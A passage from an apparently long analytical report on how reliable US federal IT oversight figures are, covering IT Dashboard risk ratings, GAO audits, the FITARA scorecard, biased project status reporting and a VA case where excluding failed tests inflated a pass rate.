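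VA again did worst. GAO saw more risk than VA did in all six of its investments, four of which VA had given the safest rating. In 2016 VA had promised to make its managers review at least the top three active risks of each investment. VA told GAO that it has since restructured the six investments and spread their functions and risks across its portfolio, and that it will reassess the ratings by the end of December 2026. Anyone checking the six ratings will now have to trace the risks into other investments.

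#### Updates were still late

GAO named two causes for the mismatches in 2026. Ratings were late, and at two agencies the rating process took longer than the quarter that OMB allows. The share of late ratings, 40%, is almost the same as in 2016, although the requirement had become easier to meet. OMB asked for monthly updates in June 2015. Nextgov's *Are CIOs being frank with the IT dashboard?* (2016) reported that OMB then planned to drop that rule for fiscal 2018 and that GAO disapproved. Guidance from August 2025 asks for quarterly updates.

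The late ratings were concentrated in a few departments. They included all nine HHS investments, all five at Commerce and all four at Homeland Security, according to Bureaucracy Times. HHS told GAO that layoffs in April 2025 had hit its ratings team in the middle of an update. GAO's sample came from that month, so it may overstate how late HHS usually is. The layoffs show how easily the figures can lapse when they depend on one small team. Education was slow because it scheduled reviews of its investments only twice a year.

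### Did the ratings predict how projects ended?

None of the four audits shows whether the risk ratings matched the risks. GAO compared each rating with documents from around the same time, so it measured only whether the CIOs' ratings agreed with the documents. A better test would take the ratings from one date and check years later which projects had delivered what they promised, at what cost and how late. That would show whether green projects did better than red ones, and whether GAO's scores, which are also forecasts, predicted trouble any better than the CIOs' ratings did.

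GAO scored the air traffic system in its highest risk category in both 2015 and 2025, and Transportation rated it lower both times. Only the project's results could show whether Transportation understated the risk for a decade or GAO's method overstates it for large programs with long risk registers.

Such a test would be feasible because the old ratings are still online, but it would have to measure each project against its original plan and track projects that agencies merged, split or reclassified.

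Until someone does this, a CIO rating is best treated as the agency's opinion, with bad ratings given more attention than good ones. An agency has little reason to rate its own project red without cause, and a red rating at least shows that someone inside was unhappy with the project, though the cause may be missing paperwork. A green rating needs other evidence to support it, such as a recent date, a comment that names specific risks, or working parts of the system already delivered.

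### The Dashboard's retirement

OMB was already retiring the Dashboard when the 2026 audit appeared. In his open letter, Barbaccia had called the reporting "a costly, inefficient process". An OMB spokesperson told Federal News Network that the change would preserve "visibility into major IT investments while reducing agency burden". Running the site costs about $3 million a year under a GSA contract, according to Bureaucracy Times, a tiny fraction of the spending it covers. Agencies presumably spend more than that on staff time to prepare the data.

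Little is known about the replacement, which GAO describes as a new, streamlined system. Bureaucracy Times reported that OMB did not answer GAO's questions or comment on the draft report. OMB plans to publish at least some of the contract data it began collecting from agencies this year, according to FedScoop's *OMB plans to make IT contract data collection public, per federal CIO*. OMB has not presented those data as the Dashboard's successor, and a list of contracts cannot show how likely a project is to fail.

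The risk ratings should continue, because FITARA requires agency CIOs to categorize their major investments by risk. But a new website would have the same weaknesses, because they come from how agencies make and update the ratings. GAO urged agencies to fix those processes before the new system arrives.

Cutting back to what the law requires could also make the ratings less current. FITARA requires agencies to report on each major investment at least twice a year, half as often as OMB's current guidance calls for. Bureaucracy Times infers that a rating updated so rarely can never show the four high-risk quarters in a row that trigger a mandatory review. But OMB could decide that a high-risk rating stands until the agency changes it, and then two updates a year would be enough to trigger a review.

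## Did better FITARA grades mean better-run IT?

In November 2015 a House committee began giving 24 agencies letter grades for how well they carried out FITARA, based largely on figures the agencies had sent to the Dashboard. Seven agencies earned a C or better on the first scorecard, and all 24 did in December 2021. Harris, who directs GAO's work on IT and cybersecurity, told Congress in *Biannual Scorecards Have Evolved and Served as Effective Oversight Tools* (2022) that the rise reflected "notable improvements". The scorecard did push agencies into some real changes, but the grades also moved because the committee or OMB changed what the grades measured. For eight years, one category was based on savings that agencies often could not document.

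### How an agency got its grade

House Oversight Committee staff chose the categories and formulas, and GAO collected the data and calculated the scores as the staff directed. When the committee released the first grades, it said it had used "self-reported data" (House Oversight Committee, 2015). It graded agencies on closing data centers, saving money through yearly reviews of their whole IT portfolios, delivering software in small stages, and being open about risk. The committee's *FITARA Implementation Scorecard* (2015) lists no As, two Bs, five Cs, 14 Ds and three Fs.

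The committee later added categories from other laws. The House Oversight Committee's *COR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2020), the tenth edition, has seven:

| Category | What earned a good grade in July 2020 | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental development | Projects that planned to deliver something usable in about six months | Agencies, through the Dashboard |
| Risk | A large share of major IT spending rated yellow or red | Agency CIOs, through the Dashboard |
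| Portfolio review savings | Large reported savings relative to the IT budget | Agencies' savings files and the President's budget |
| Data centers | Progress toward goals that OMB had set | Agencies, through the Dashboard |
| Software licenses | A complete list of licenses that the agency used in buying decisions | GAO's tracking of its own recommendations |
| Modernization funds | A dedicated fund under the CIO's control | Agencies' answers to the committee |
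| Cybersecurity | High marks from inspectors general and progress on OMB's goals | Inspectors general and OMB |

An agency also lost a full letter from its overall grade if its CIO did not report to the agency's head or deputy.

A grade on this scorecard could rise for four reasons:

- **Better management.** The agency runs its IT better than before.
- **Better paperwork.** The agency files data that it used to file late or not at all.
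- **A changed definition.** OMB or the committee changes what counts, or how a number becomes a letter.
- **A dropped category.** The committee stops grading something the agency did badly. If it drops a category in which the agency had an A, the overall grade tends to fall.

In the July 2020 scorecard, the committee eased the grading curve for risk and savings, two categories in which it ranked the agencies and gave out a fixed number of each letter. It had previously given five As, five Bs, five Cs, five Ds and four Fs in each category, and it now gave eight As, six Bs, five Cs, three Ds and two Fs. Under the old curve, 13 of the 24 agencies would have received a lower grade for risk with the same figures, and 13 would have received a lower grade for savings. This was also the first scorecard in which every agency got at least a C overall.

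Bloomberg Government's *Metrics Changes Thwart Agencies' FITARA Progress* notes that every edition of the scorecard after the second had added or altered a category, so an agency's grades from different years were based on different criteria.

### An A for admitting risk

The risk category rewarded agencies for reporting more risk. The House Oversight Committee (2015) feared that the CIOs' ratings were "overly optimistic and not realistic", so it gave an A to the five agencies with the smallest share of major IT spending rated green and an F to the four with the largest. This gave agencies an incentive that ran against their several reasons to rate projects green.

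CIOs did report more risk, rating 61% of major IT spending yellow or red in December 2021, up from 24% in November 2015. Harris counted the increase as an improvement. GAO's comparisons of CIO ratings with project documents also suggest improvement, since the two matched more often in 2025 than in 2015.

The FITARA formula rewarded agencies for reporting more risk, whether or not their ratings were accurate. The Social Security Administration got an F in July 2020 for rating only $6 million of its $234 million in major IT spending as at risk, and the committee did not say that those ratings were wrong. The Education Department dropped from an A to a B after the share it reported as at risk fell from 89% to 84%. An agency that fixed its worst projects and reported this honestly could expect a lower grade.

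Yellow and red ratings counted equally toward the grade, although only a red rating can lead to a mandatory review. An agency could therefore earn an A by turning green projects yellow, without risking a review. GAO found that just 17 major investments stayed red for four quarters in a row between November 2020 and August 2023, when agencies were rating most of their major IT spending as at risk.

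The scorecard's own history shows how abruptly the ratings could change:

| Share of major IT spending rated yellow or red | Nov. 2015 | Nov. 2017 | Dec. 2018 | Dec. 2019 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 19% | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Health and Human Services | 11% | 43% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Justice | 9% | 27% | 15% | 100% | 85% |
| National Science Foundation | 0% | 0% | 89% | 17% | 100% |
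| Energy | 4% | 14% | 93% | 52% | 15% |
| Social Security | 10% | 52% | 70% | 14% | 3% |

Some of these swings may be real, especially at the National Science Foundation, which had only $63 million in major investments. The falls at Energy and Social Security also show that not every agency was chasing a better grade, since both ended up with an F. But VA rated all its major investments, totaling $2.2 billion, as at risk in four consecutive editions. Ratings like that are no more useful to an overseer than all-green ones, because they don't show which projects need help.

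The risk category stopped counting toward the grade in early 2024. By April 2025, VA was giving the safest possible rating to most of its investments in GAO's latest audit. That is what one would expect if VA had been responding to the scorecard, but it isn't proof, because these may not be the same investments VA rated earlier.

The replacement category, CIO investment evaluation, is scored by the share of major investments that the CIO has evaluated in the current or previous fiscal year, according to the method MeriTalk hosts. How risky the CIO rates those investments doesn't affect the score. For the September 2024 edition, a rating from October 2022 would have been recent enough. MeriTalk reported that five agencies went from an F to an A in this category within the year, and 23 of the 24 agencies had an A by September. They earned it by keeping their evaluations current. The Department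 of Labor's *A for modernization* (2024) reports a score of 100% and adds that none of the department's investments was high risk, but the score would have been the same if all of them had been.

### Software licenses

Agencies that don't know which software licenses they own can easily buy too many. When the committee added a software licensing category in June 2017, 21 of the 24 agencies failed it. In July 2020, 23 had an A, and by that December all 24 had a complete inventory, so the committee retired the category.

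This improvement is better supported than most. An agency earned a C for a complete, regularly updated inventory and an A if it also used the inventory to make cost-effective decisions. GAO judged this by checking whether the agency had carried out recommendations from a 2014 audit. The only agency to fail in July 2020 was the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, which was still keeping its list by hand.

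A license inventory saves money only if the agency compares it with what people use. A January 2024 GAO review of the five most widely used licenses at nine agencies found that the agencies had not fully determined whether they were buying too many or too few. All nine had an A when the committee stopped grading licenses. The grade correctly showed that agencies now had inventories, but it was a poor guide to whether they were buying the right number of licenses.

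### Data centers

Agencies had reported different data center savings to different overseers. For the first scorecard, the Treasury Department had reported $1,047 million in savings to GAO but $408 million to Congress. The Transportation Department had reported $77 million to GAO and $3 million to Congress. The House Oversight Committee converted both figures to percentages of each agency's savings goal and averaged them, without trying to find out which figure was right. Transportation averaged 17% and received an F.

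By July 2020 the grade combined progress on savings (30%), closures (30%), virtualization (20%), and energy metering (20%). Virtualization means running several virtual servers on one machine. The committee left out uptime (how much of the time a center is running) and utilization (how hard its servers are working) because it doubted the data. That was sensible, but it meant the grade omitted utilization, the most direct sign of waste.

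Agencies closed several thousand data centers. They reported saving $4.7 billion from fiscal 2012 to 2019, according to a hearing covered in GovCIO Media's *FITARA Reaches Milestone as All Agencies Get Passing Scores for First Time*.

The grades are a poor record of that progress because OMB changed the criteria partway through. In June 2019 it narrowed its definition of a data center, which took more than 2,000 smaller facilities off agencies' lists. It also set new goals, and the grade measured progress toward them. OMB and the agencies had saved more than $2.0 billion in the three fiscal years to 2018, and the next savings goal was $241.5 million.

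The committee gave no data center grades in June 2019. When the grades returned that December, the number of As had risen from five to ten. Energy went from an F to an A, then to a D seven months later. VA went from an F to a B and back to an F. No department's data centers can improve and then deteriorate that much so quickly, so most of the movement must come from the goals and the reporting. MeriTalk pointed out that the Agriculture Department rose from an F to an A in July 2020, a few months after GAO had recommended that it do more to save money on data centers.

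In December 2021 all 24 agencies had an A in the category. Representative Gerry Connolly, the Virginia Democrat who wrote FITARA and chaired the subcommittee, said he viewed this with "a bit of a jaundice eye", according to Federal News Network's *Reporter's Notebook*. The committee retired the category even though subcommittee members were still disputing OMB's definition.

### Incremental development

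Large software projects fail less often when teams deliver working parts every few months instead of everything at the end. OMB has required delivery every six months since 2012. In 2015 the committee graded agencies on the share of projects that had delivered something usable in each six-month period.

By July 2020 the data for that formula no longer existed, so the committee began to count projects with at least one activity *planned* to deliver in about six months. It still wrote that the ten agencies with an A "were delivering functionality in an incremental fashion". Harris testified that the share of such projects had risen from 58% in 2015 to 81% in 2021, and described both figures as plans. But according to the committee, the 2015 figure measured delivery. If so, the comparison is between what teams did in 2015 and what they planned to do in 2021.

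The new formula changed how the agencies ranked. Energy, which had seven projects in all, rose from 19% to 100%. Defense fell from 93% to 53% and Labor from 92% to 50%.

The best outside comparison dates from November 2017, when GAO reported that agency CIOs had certified only 62% of major software investments as using adequate incremental development. In that month's scorecard, the median agency scored 92%. The two numbers count different things, since an investment can contain many projects and a CIO may hold back certification for reasons other than slow delivery. Neither number comes from checking whether working software arrived on time. But a gap this large suggests that the scorecard was generous, and GAO recommended that agencies and OMB make their reporting more accurate.

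### Savings from portfolio reviews

The yearly portfolio reviews began in 2012 as an OMB program called PortfolioStat, meant to find duplicate systems and other waste. The committee divided the savings each agency reported by its IT budget for the latest three years. On the first scorecard, it graded agencies against the leader, Social Security, whose reported savings came to 5.7% of its IT budget, and later it ranked the agencies.

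The formula counted savings back to 2012 but only three years of budget, so an agency could keep a good grade for years without saving anything new. HHS's score rose from 0.4% in November 2017 to 25.3% in May 2018, then stayed near 26% through July 2020. The Office of Personnel Management's score rose from 1.1% to 32.3% in six months. These agencies probably reported older savings all at once rather than saving that much in half a year.

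GAO looked behind some of the savings figures in 2024. The Dashboard showed that ten agencies had credited portfolio reviews with $629 million in savings between 2012 and 2023. GAO asked for the evidence and found a problem with every agency's figure:

- HHS, Interior, Treasury and the US Agency for International Development said their own numbers were wrong. Interior had put $38 million of its $91 million in the wrong category. OMB had moved the other $53 million there in 2015 from a different initiative.
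- Homeland Security, Justice and Labor said that at least some of their savings came from OMB's data collection process. But that process is only a way of reporting savings, not a review that could produce them. Homeland Security alone accounted for almost half of the $629 million.
- Transportation credited its inspector general's work. The inspector general's office replied that it did no yearly assessment of the program in question and was unsure how the department had calculated the savings.
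- Social Security no longer had records for the review savings it had reported through 2015, because it normally discards such files after seven years.

Several agencies offered the file they had used to report their savings as proof of those savings. OMB staff told GAO that accuracy was the agencies' responsibility and that OMB lacked the resources to verify everything. OMB ended the PortfolioStat reviews in 2017, yet agencies credited portfolio reviews with another $148 million in savings over the next six years. Some of those savings could be genuine because agencies still had to review their own portfolios, but GAO found that none of the 24 agencies fully met that requirement.

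These findings mean that nobody can use the savings figures to judge whether the reviews worked, but they do not show that the savings never happened. Some were real but filed under the wrong heading, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said its figure was too low. OMB said the report's recommendations rested on "incorrect interpretations and applications of FITARA", as Burgan reported for MeriTalk, but that objection is about what the law requires of OMB and the agencies.

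The scorecard's supporters quote a much larger savings total. Harris said that savings from annual portfolio reviews had grown from $3.4 billion to $23.5 billion, including about $7 billion from data centers and $1 billion from software licenses. The $629 million covers only the savings that agencies' Dashboard entries tied to the reviews themselves, so GAO's 2024 findings do not discredit the rest, though the rest also comes from agencies' reports. By December 2025, MeriTalk was describing a total of $31.4 billion as GAO's finding.

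### Grades that moved when the data or the categories changed

The cybersecurity grade originally had two equal halves: marks from inspectors general, and agencies' progress on a set of cybersecurity goals that OMB tracked. The goals ended in 2021, so for the July 2022 edition the committee had only the inspectors general's marks, which were usually lower than the scores for progress on the goals. Ten agencies got an F and nine got a D, compared with no Fs and six Ds seven months earlier, according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Data Gaps Lower FITARA Scores*. Nothing suggests that federal security declined as sharply over those months.

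Connolly told the hearing that the administration had "only itself to blame". MeriTalk reported that Harris said that December it was unclear whether OMB was "sitting on that information" or did not have it. OMB published a new cybersecurity progress report the same day. The committee's later formula again combined the inspectors general's assessments with OMB's scores.

Retiring the data center category also pulled down the July 2022 grades, because every agency had an A in it. The number of Bs fell from ten to seven, and only one agency kept an A. Harris and Franks (2022), in *Evolving the Scorecard Remains Important for Monitoring Agencies' Progress*, nonetheless cited the retirement of categories as a sign of steady improvement. That is fair for the license inventories, but once the committee retires a category, it no longer checks whether agencies keep up the work.

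The scorecard's biggest overhaul came in early 2024. Portfolio review savings stopped counting after 16 scorecards, nine months before GAO published its findings about the data. Risk, data centers and CIO reporting still appeared but no longer affected the overall grade, and cloud computing and CIO investment evaluation were added. Agencies received one A, ten Bs, ten Cs and three Ds. Harris attributed much of the decline to the new cloud category, according to FedScoop. Eight months later, agencies received 13 As, ten Bs and one C. At least part of the gain came from CIOs catching up on overdue ratings, though agencies may well have improved their cloud buying too.

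### What the scorecard's defenders can claim

The grades gave Congress a reason to keep returning to a dull subject. At the July 2022 hearing, the fourteenth on FITARA, Connolly said he knew of no other law whose implementation Congress had overseen so consistently, according to a House transcript.

The clearest change was in who CIOs reported to. When the committee began tracking this, 12 of the 24 CIOs had no direct reporting line to their agency's head or deputy. By July 2022, 16 reported directly, six had a partial arrangement, and two had no direct line. Anyone can check reporting lines on an organization chart, and CIOs told GAO that reporting directly mattered for their authority over IT.

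The Education Department, whose overall grade rose from an F to a B+ by July 2020, also has a good case that its IT improved. Its CIO, Jason Gray, testified that the department had moved its data to the cloud, cut storage costs from $1.43 to 12 cents per gigabyte, and replaced about 5,000 laptops, some of which had taken 20 minutes to start. Those figures are also self-reported, but they describe better service for staff, not just better reporting.

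Grades also stayed low in some categories where the data came from outside the agency. On the July 2022 scorecard, 11 agencies received an F for their move to new telecommunications contracts, based on GSA's tracking, in addition to the ten cybersecurity Fs based on data from inspectors general. An agency could not raise those grades by changing its own entries on the Dashboard. The contrast is only suggestive, because moving telephone services may be harder than meeting a data center goal.

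Harris's testimony that the scorecards were "effective oversight tools" deserves some skepticism, because GAO had gathered the data and calculated the scores. The testimony's evidence of success is also mainly the grades themselves and the figures behind them. Neither the committee nor GAO's testimony shows whether agencies with rising grades finished more projects on time and on budget, which would be a better measure. The committee also graded all 24 large agencies at once, so there was no ungraded group for comparison, and OMB was pressing for many of the same changes at the time. In December 2022, Harris and Franks acknowledged that the government's difficulties in buying, developing, managing and securing IT "persist".

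### Could Congress bring it back?

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee decided in 2023 not to continue the scorecard. Connolly, by then the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, issued his own editions and discussed them at roundtables instead of formal hearings. The last came out in September 2024, and Connolly has since died.

Representative Walkinshaw, who wants the scorecard revived, was once Gerry Connolly's chief of staff. MeriTalk reported in December 2025 that Walkinshaw and another Virginia Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, had discussed a modernized version with stronger categories for AI and cybersecurity. Walkinshaw sees its return as part of rebuilding government after DOGE, Wakeman reported in November 2026. Dille, Robles and colleagues expect the new Democratic Congress to take up FITARA oversight (*What the midterm results mean for federal tech policy*, 2026).

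A new scorecard would need new data because OMB is retiring the Dashboard, which five of the FITARA scorecard's eight components drew on in December 2021. Walkinshaw has suggested a law that would make agencies compile the data for a single modernization scorecard. That would secure the supply of figures, but they would still come from the agencies being graded.

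## Why do reported figures tend to flatter the agency?

When the Dashboard's cost and schedule ratings were wrong, they more often made a project look worse than it was, but the CIO ratings tended to make projects look better. In 2016 GAO disagreed with the CIOs about 73 investments and saw more risk than they did in 60 of them. Software calculated the cost and schedule ratings, while officials chose the CIO ratings, so the flattery seems to come more from people's choices than from formulas. Most of the causes that auditors and researchers have found are much less serious than lying.

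### Ratings that nobody updates

If an agency does nothing, its old rating stays on the site. GAO asked agencies why they had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings it checked for April 2015. Defense updated its ratings only twice a year, and the other reasons were mostly routine. Agriculture was switching software. At HHS, computer and human errors kept two updates from posting. Commerce had not received good data on one project that month and said it therefore had no valid basis for changing the rating. Under that reasoning, a team can keep a good rating by sending bad data or none.

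Late updates don't always favor the agency, though. GAO's 2012 audit covered 313 investments at six agencies, and 166 of them had changed rating at least once since the Dashboard opened. By March 2012, 68 of the 166 had a riskier rating than at the start, 67 had a safer one, and the rest had returned to their original rating. An outdated rating could hide an improvement about as easily as a setback. Delay therefore explains why ratings are wrong better than it explains why they favor the agency, except where an agency checks its green projects least often, as Homeland Security did.

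### Rating the paperwork

Six of the agencies in GAO's 2016 audit checked that a project kept a risk log and had plans for its risks, but did not consider the risks themselves. Agencies probably drift into this because confirming that a log exists is easier than judging whether a contractor is about to quit, which takes knowledge of the project and may start an argument with its managers. OMB's suggested checks also pointed toward this approach. A rating based on paperwork can be too harsh if a sound project is missing documents. But a team that wants a better rating can fix its documents much more easily than its project, so over time this method should favor the agency.

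### Defense's private scale

Defense considered its projects inherently risky and rated them relative to one another. GAO's 2012 audit shows that this made three troubled business systems look less risky than they were.

| System | Problems GAO reported in 2012 | Defense's rating, July 2009 to March 2012 | Defense's comment on the Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force accounting system | Two years late, about $500 million over an estimate of $1.1 billion | Low or moderately low risk | "program is being closely monitored" |
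| Army finance system | Ten months late, and users reported inaccurate data | Moderately low risk | "program schedule being closely monitored" |
| Army supply system | About two years late, about $300 million over an estimate of $3.9 billion | Low or moderately low risk | "no outstanding issues or concerns" |

Defense officials told GAO that the overruns were small next to the department's total IT spending, that its large IT programs took seven years on average, and that each program had a plan to reduce its risks. GAO replied that Defense's guidance tells staff to measure each program against that program's own cost and schedule estimates. A plan also doesn't reduce a risk until someone carries it out. The seven-year average doesn't help Defense's case much, since a two-year delay is 29% of seven years.

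The Defense Department agreed in 2012 to change its method. In April 2015 it still rated the Air Force accounting system green, but GAO scored it red.

### What a bad rating sets off

Defense staff also considered the consequences of a bad rating. Their slides for the department's June 2011 round of ratings noted a need to "balance" the ratings and warned that a yellow or red one could lead to an OMB review. Defense rated an investment red only if it planned to restructure or cancel it, or had already done so. Its red ratings therefore gave no early warning, and through March 2012 none of its active investments had one.

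GAO concluded that Defense was "masking significant investment risks". The slides are good evidence that staff knew the possible consequences of a bad rating, but they don't prove that anyone changed a particular rating to avoid a review. Defense maintained that none of its investments was high risk. The consequences have since become more serious, because under FITARA a project that stays red can lose its development money.

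Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target, because people judged by it start trying to improve the measure itself. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that the pressure to meet the target also distorts the work the measure was supposed to track.

In a well-studied example from the early 2000s, the government set waiting-time targets for the English health service and gave hospitals public star ratings that depended heavily on meeting them. Managers of badly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) found that reported waiting times improved markedly, and that some managers gamed the targets. Ambulance crews were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and in some areas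 the recorded times bunched just below eight minutes, which traffic and distance would not produce. Emergency departments had four hours to deal with each patient, and some left patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock would not start. Staff corrupted the ambulance figures, as Goodhart's law predicts, while the emergency department figures could be accurate even though patients got worse care, which is Campbell's point.

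GAO did not run a test like the ambulance one on the Dashboard. The closest evidence in its 2012 audit is one agency's worry that monthly scrutiny could lead managers to "perform to the test" instead of managing well. But five of the six agencies also told GAO that reporting to the Dashboard had improved their data. One said its managers were surprised by how much the public could see, which pushed them to send accurate data on time. These are agencies' opinions, but they fit the English experience, in which public targets brought both real improvement and gaming. Both raise the reported number, so an outsider cannot distinguish them using the number alone.

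### Why project staff hold back bad news

A CIO who used a sensible scale and updated ratings on time could still get them wrong, because the information comes from project teams, who may be reluctant to pass on bad news. Researchers call this reluctance the "mum effect" and have studied it in IT projects since the late 1990s, mostly through experiments and surveys.

In one of the early experiments, *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) asked participants whether they would report trouble in an IT project. The researchers varied how much damage silence would cause and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen, and their model explained a significant part of people's reluctance to report.

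Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly. They confirmed that people who think bad news should be reported feel more responsible for reporting it, though only to someone inside the organization. Several other results did not hold up. Wrongdoing made no significant difference to how responsible people felt, and those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, the reverse of the original finding. If the newer result is right, a sense of duty alone will not get bad news to the CIO, because such news usually has to go up that chain.

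*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* distinguishes two causes of false reports. Error occurs when a manager misjudges the project, and bias occurs when a manager sees a problem but softens it in the report. Together they can make a project's reported status very different from its true status, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the bias.

Snow, Keil and Wallace estimated in 2007 that managers slant 60% of status reports on high-risk IT projects, and that the slant is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Out of ten reports, about four would be too optimistic, two too pessimistic and four not slanted. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an article for MIT Sloan Management Review by Keil and three colleagues, describes the work as a review of the records of 56 experienced project managers. But Keil, Smith and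 colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, say it grew out of a simulation that drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers. The 60% is therefore an estimate from a model rather than a count of slanted reports.

Surveys give a better idea of when people slant their reports:

- **A powerful boss.** Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers for a study published in 2009. The power of the executive in charge, the manager's trust in that executive, and how well the executive communicated all affected how selectively managers reported. Optimistic slanting made the reports worse, and projects with better reports performed better.
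- **Ambition and office climate.** In a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, those who liked taking risks or had higher career ambitions were more likely to misreport. People in offices that followed rules strictly misreported less than those in offices where self-interest ruled.
- **Big projects with weak controls.** A survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government systems, published through the Association for Information Systems, found more slanted reporting on projects that were large, important or short on controls.

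The last result is a reason to doubt the Dashboard's figures, since it covered the largest and most important federal projects. However, all these surveys also rely on self-reporting, and they may understate the problem because respondents have to admit to misreporting.

#### On the way up

Slanting can also build up as a report rises through an organization. At EPA, for example, figures go from project staff to a senior official in their program office and then to the CIO. If each of the three had an 80% chance of passing on a warning without softening it, the warning would get through intact only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). GAO's 2016 results are consistent with this. Project managers' slant in the 2007 estimate favored optimism by about two to one, while GAO's disagreements with the CIOs ran 60 to 13 in the same direction, or more than four to one. The two measure different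 things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Sometimes bad news reaches the people at the top and they do nothing about it. The Sloan article describes HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance site that failed when it opened in October 2013. Consultants had given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials reportedly heard about it in April. Lawmakers said Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track. In a study of three failed Canadian IT projects, an employee recalled that many managers would not accept the problems because the pressure to continue was so high.

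#### When scrutiny makes it worse

Closer checking can make project teams report more defensively. Keil and colleagues studied nine IT projects in one state's government through 118 interviews with 95 people. The state's IT oversight board could withdraw a project's certification, and the state controller could not release money for a major project without it. In some projects, the team came to see the board's auditors as unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and asked for more, which made the team more defensive.

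The board sponsored the research, and nine projects in one state can't show how common this cycle is. Eight of the nine had green ratings from the board when the researchers chose them, so the sample wasn't simply a set of known failures. The federal arrangement is similar, since the officials who read a red rating can also stop a project's funding.

### How 44% became 89%

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a wrong figure came from carelessness or intent. A case at Veterans Affairs is an exception, because the department's inspector general read the staff's emails.

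In 2020 VA was about to switch its hospital in Spokane, Washington, to a new electronic health record system, the first site in a program costing billions of dollars. After training, staff had to score at least 80% on tests before they could use the system. In December 2020 inspectors reviewing the training asked for all the data VA had collected on it. In January they instead received a slide reporting that staff had passed 89% of the tests in three attempts or fewer.

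The VA inspector general's *Senior Staff Gave Inaccurate Information to OIG Reviewers of Electronic Health Record Training* (2022) traces the origin of that number. A mid-December draft of the slide gave it as 44%. The director for training strategy thought this was too low to fit what VA's leaders had seen of the trainees, so she told contractors to remove outliers and recalculate. By outliers she meant 30 people who had taken the same test more than ten times, one of them 29 times. The contractors also removed every failed test.

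Suppose staff take 100 tests, pass 44 within three attempts, pass another 5 after more attempts, and never pass the remaining 51. The pass rate within three attempts is 44%. If someone deletes the 51 failures, it becomes 44 out of 49, or 90%. The new rate measures only how quickly staff passed the tests they eventually passed, not how many they failed.

The outliers were about 2% of trainees, far too few to double the pass rate, but neither VA leader questioned the result. The training director asked her boss, the executive director, whether to tell the inspectors about the outliers or "let it ride and defend it if they ask". Her boss signed off on a version that left them out.

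In March 2021 VA had still not sent the raw data, so the inspectors went through the two leaders' emails and found the 44% draft. They asked for the data again and got it in April, but could not reproduce the 89%. A statistician in the inspector general's office could come close only by leaving out all the failures, and a contractor who had supervised the analysis confirmed that this was how the figure had been calculated. More than 3,000 tests were left out, according to the inspector general's summary.

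The inspector general found "careless disregard" for accuracy but no intent to mislead, and concluded that the two leaders seemed not to know that the failures were missing. That seems fair on the evidence, although they did know about the outliers and chose not to mention them. They also checked the 44% because it looked wrong and accepted the 89% because it looked right. Officials who do this can produce flattering figures for years without writing down a number they believe to be false.

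VA accepted the findings, and the executive director moved to another part of the department. If the inspectors had relied on the slide, the public would have seen an 89% pass rate, with no sign on the slide that it was wrong.

### Errors in the other direction

Some people overstate risk. Homeland Security suggested that project teams inflate their risk scores, but the evidence is thin because its officials were defending a green rating at the time. The suggestion is still plausible, since a project's own managers read its risk register and can respond with staff or money. Snow, Keil and Wallace also estimate that about one report in five leans toward pessimism.

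Some CIOs, including GSA's on its contracts system, rated programs more cautiously than GAO did. Commerce rated a weather data program yellow and debated rating it red, because the team had not been open about its work and had listed only generic risks. GAO scored the program green because the listed risks had low scores. The CIO's office was probably the better judge, since a score based on a team's risk register will be too favorable if the team leaves out its problems.

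Whether a figure is likely to be too favorable or too unfavorable therefore depends a good deal on who reads it and what they can do about it. If the reader can cut the budget or order a review, as OMB can with a CIO rating, the figure is likely to be too favorable. If the reader can send help, as a manager can after reading a risk register, some teams will overstate their problems. The FITARA scorecard's risk grade rewarded agencies for admitting risk, and VA rated every major project as at risk. If the reader checks only whether the documents are in order, the figure mostly measures the documents. If nobody seems to be reading the figure, it is likely to be old and could be wrong in either direction.

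## What do audits and review meetings catch?

Auditors who can see the evidence behind a figure can usually tell whether it overstates the agency's performance, but they have had much less success in keeping figures accurate afterwards. Review meetings on troubled projects may help, but agencies have held few of them, and most of the evidence that the meetings work comes from the officials who ran them.

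### Rescoring projects from their own risk lists

GAO has rescored CIO ratings twice, using ratings from April 2015 and April 2025. The first time, it averaged the weighted risks in each project's risk register. An agency that dismisses a score built from its own numbers usually has to question its own project teams, as Homeland Security did. The method adds little work for agencies, because most projects already keep a register.

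The main weakness of GAO's method is that the project team writes the risk register. In GAO's worked example, ten risks have an average weight of 4.3, which makes the investment yellow. If the team added five trivial risks, the average would fall to 2.9 and the investment would turn green, although it faced the same dangers. Leaving out the single worst risk would cut the average to 1.8. An auditor could keep trivial risks from lowering the score by averaging only the three worst, but a team could still omit a serious one. GAO's only protection against omissions was to read briefings and other audits, which led it to change nine of the 95 scores.

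The scoring also gives little weight to rare disasters. A risk with a very low probability and a very high impact, such as failure of the whole system, counts as moderate, the same as a very likely risk with a very low impact, so it adds no more to the score.

GAO wrote that it did not intend the method as a model for agencies. That is sensible, because teams would have a reason to pad their registers if they knew an average would decide their rating. GAO's scores were harder to game because it used registers from March 2015, the month before its audit began.

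Rescoring is also slow and covers few projects. The 2016 audit scored 95 of the more than 770 investments on the Dashboard, about one in eight. GAO published its results 14 months after the date of the ratings, and in 2026 the gap was 18 months. By then a failing project may have spent another year's budget. Rescoring is therefore better at exposing a faulty rating process than at giving timely warning about a particular project.

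### Forecasting the final cost

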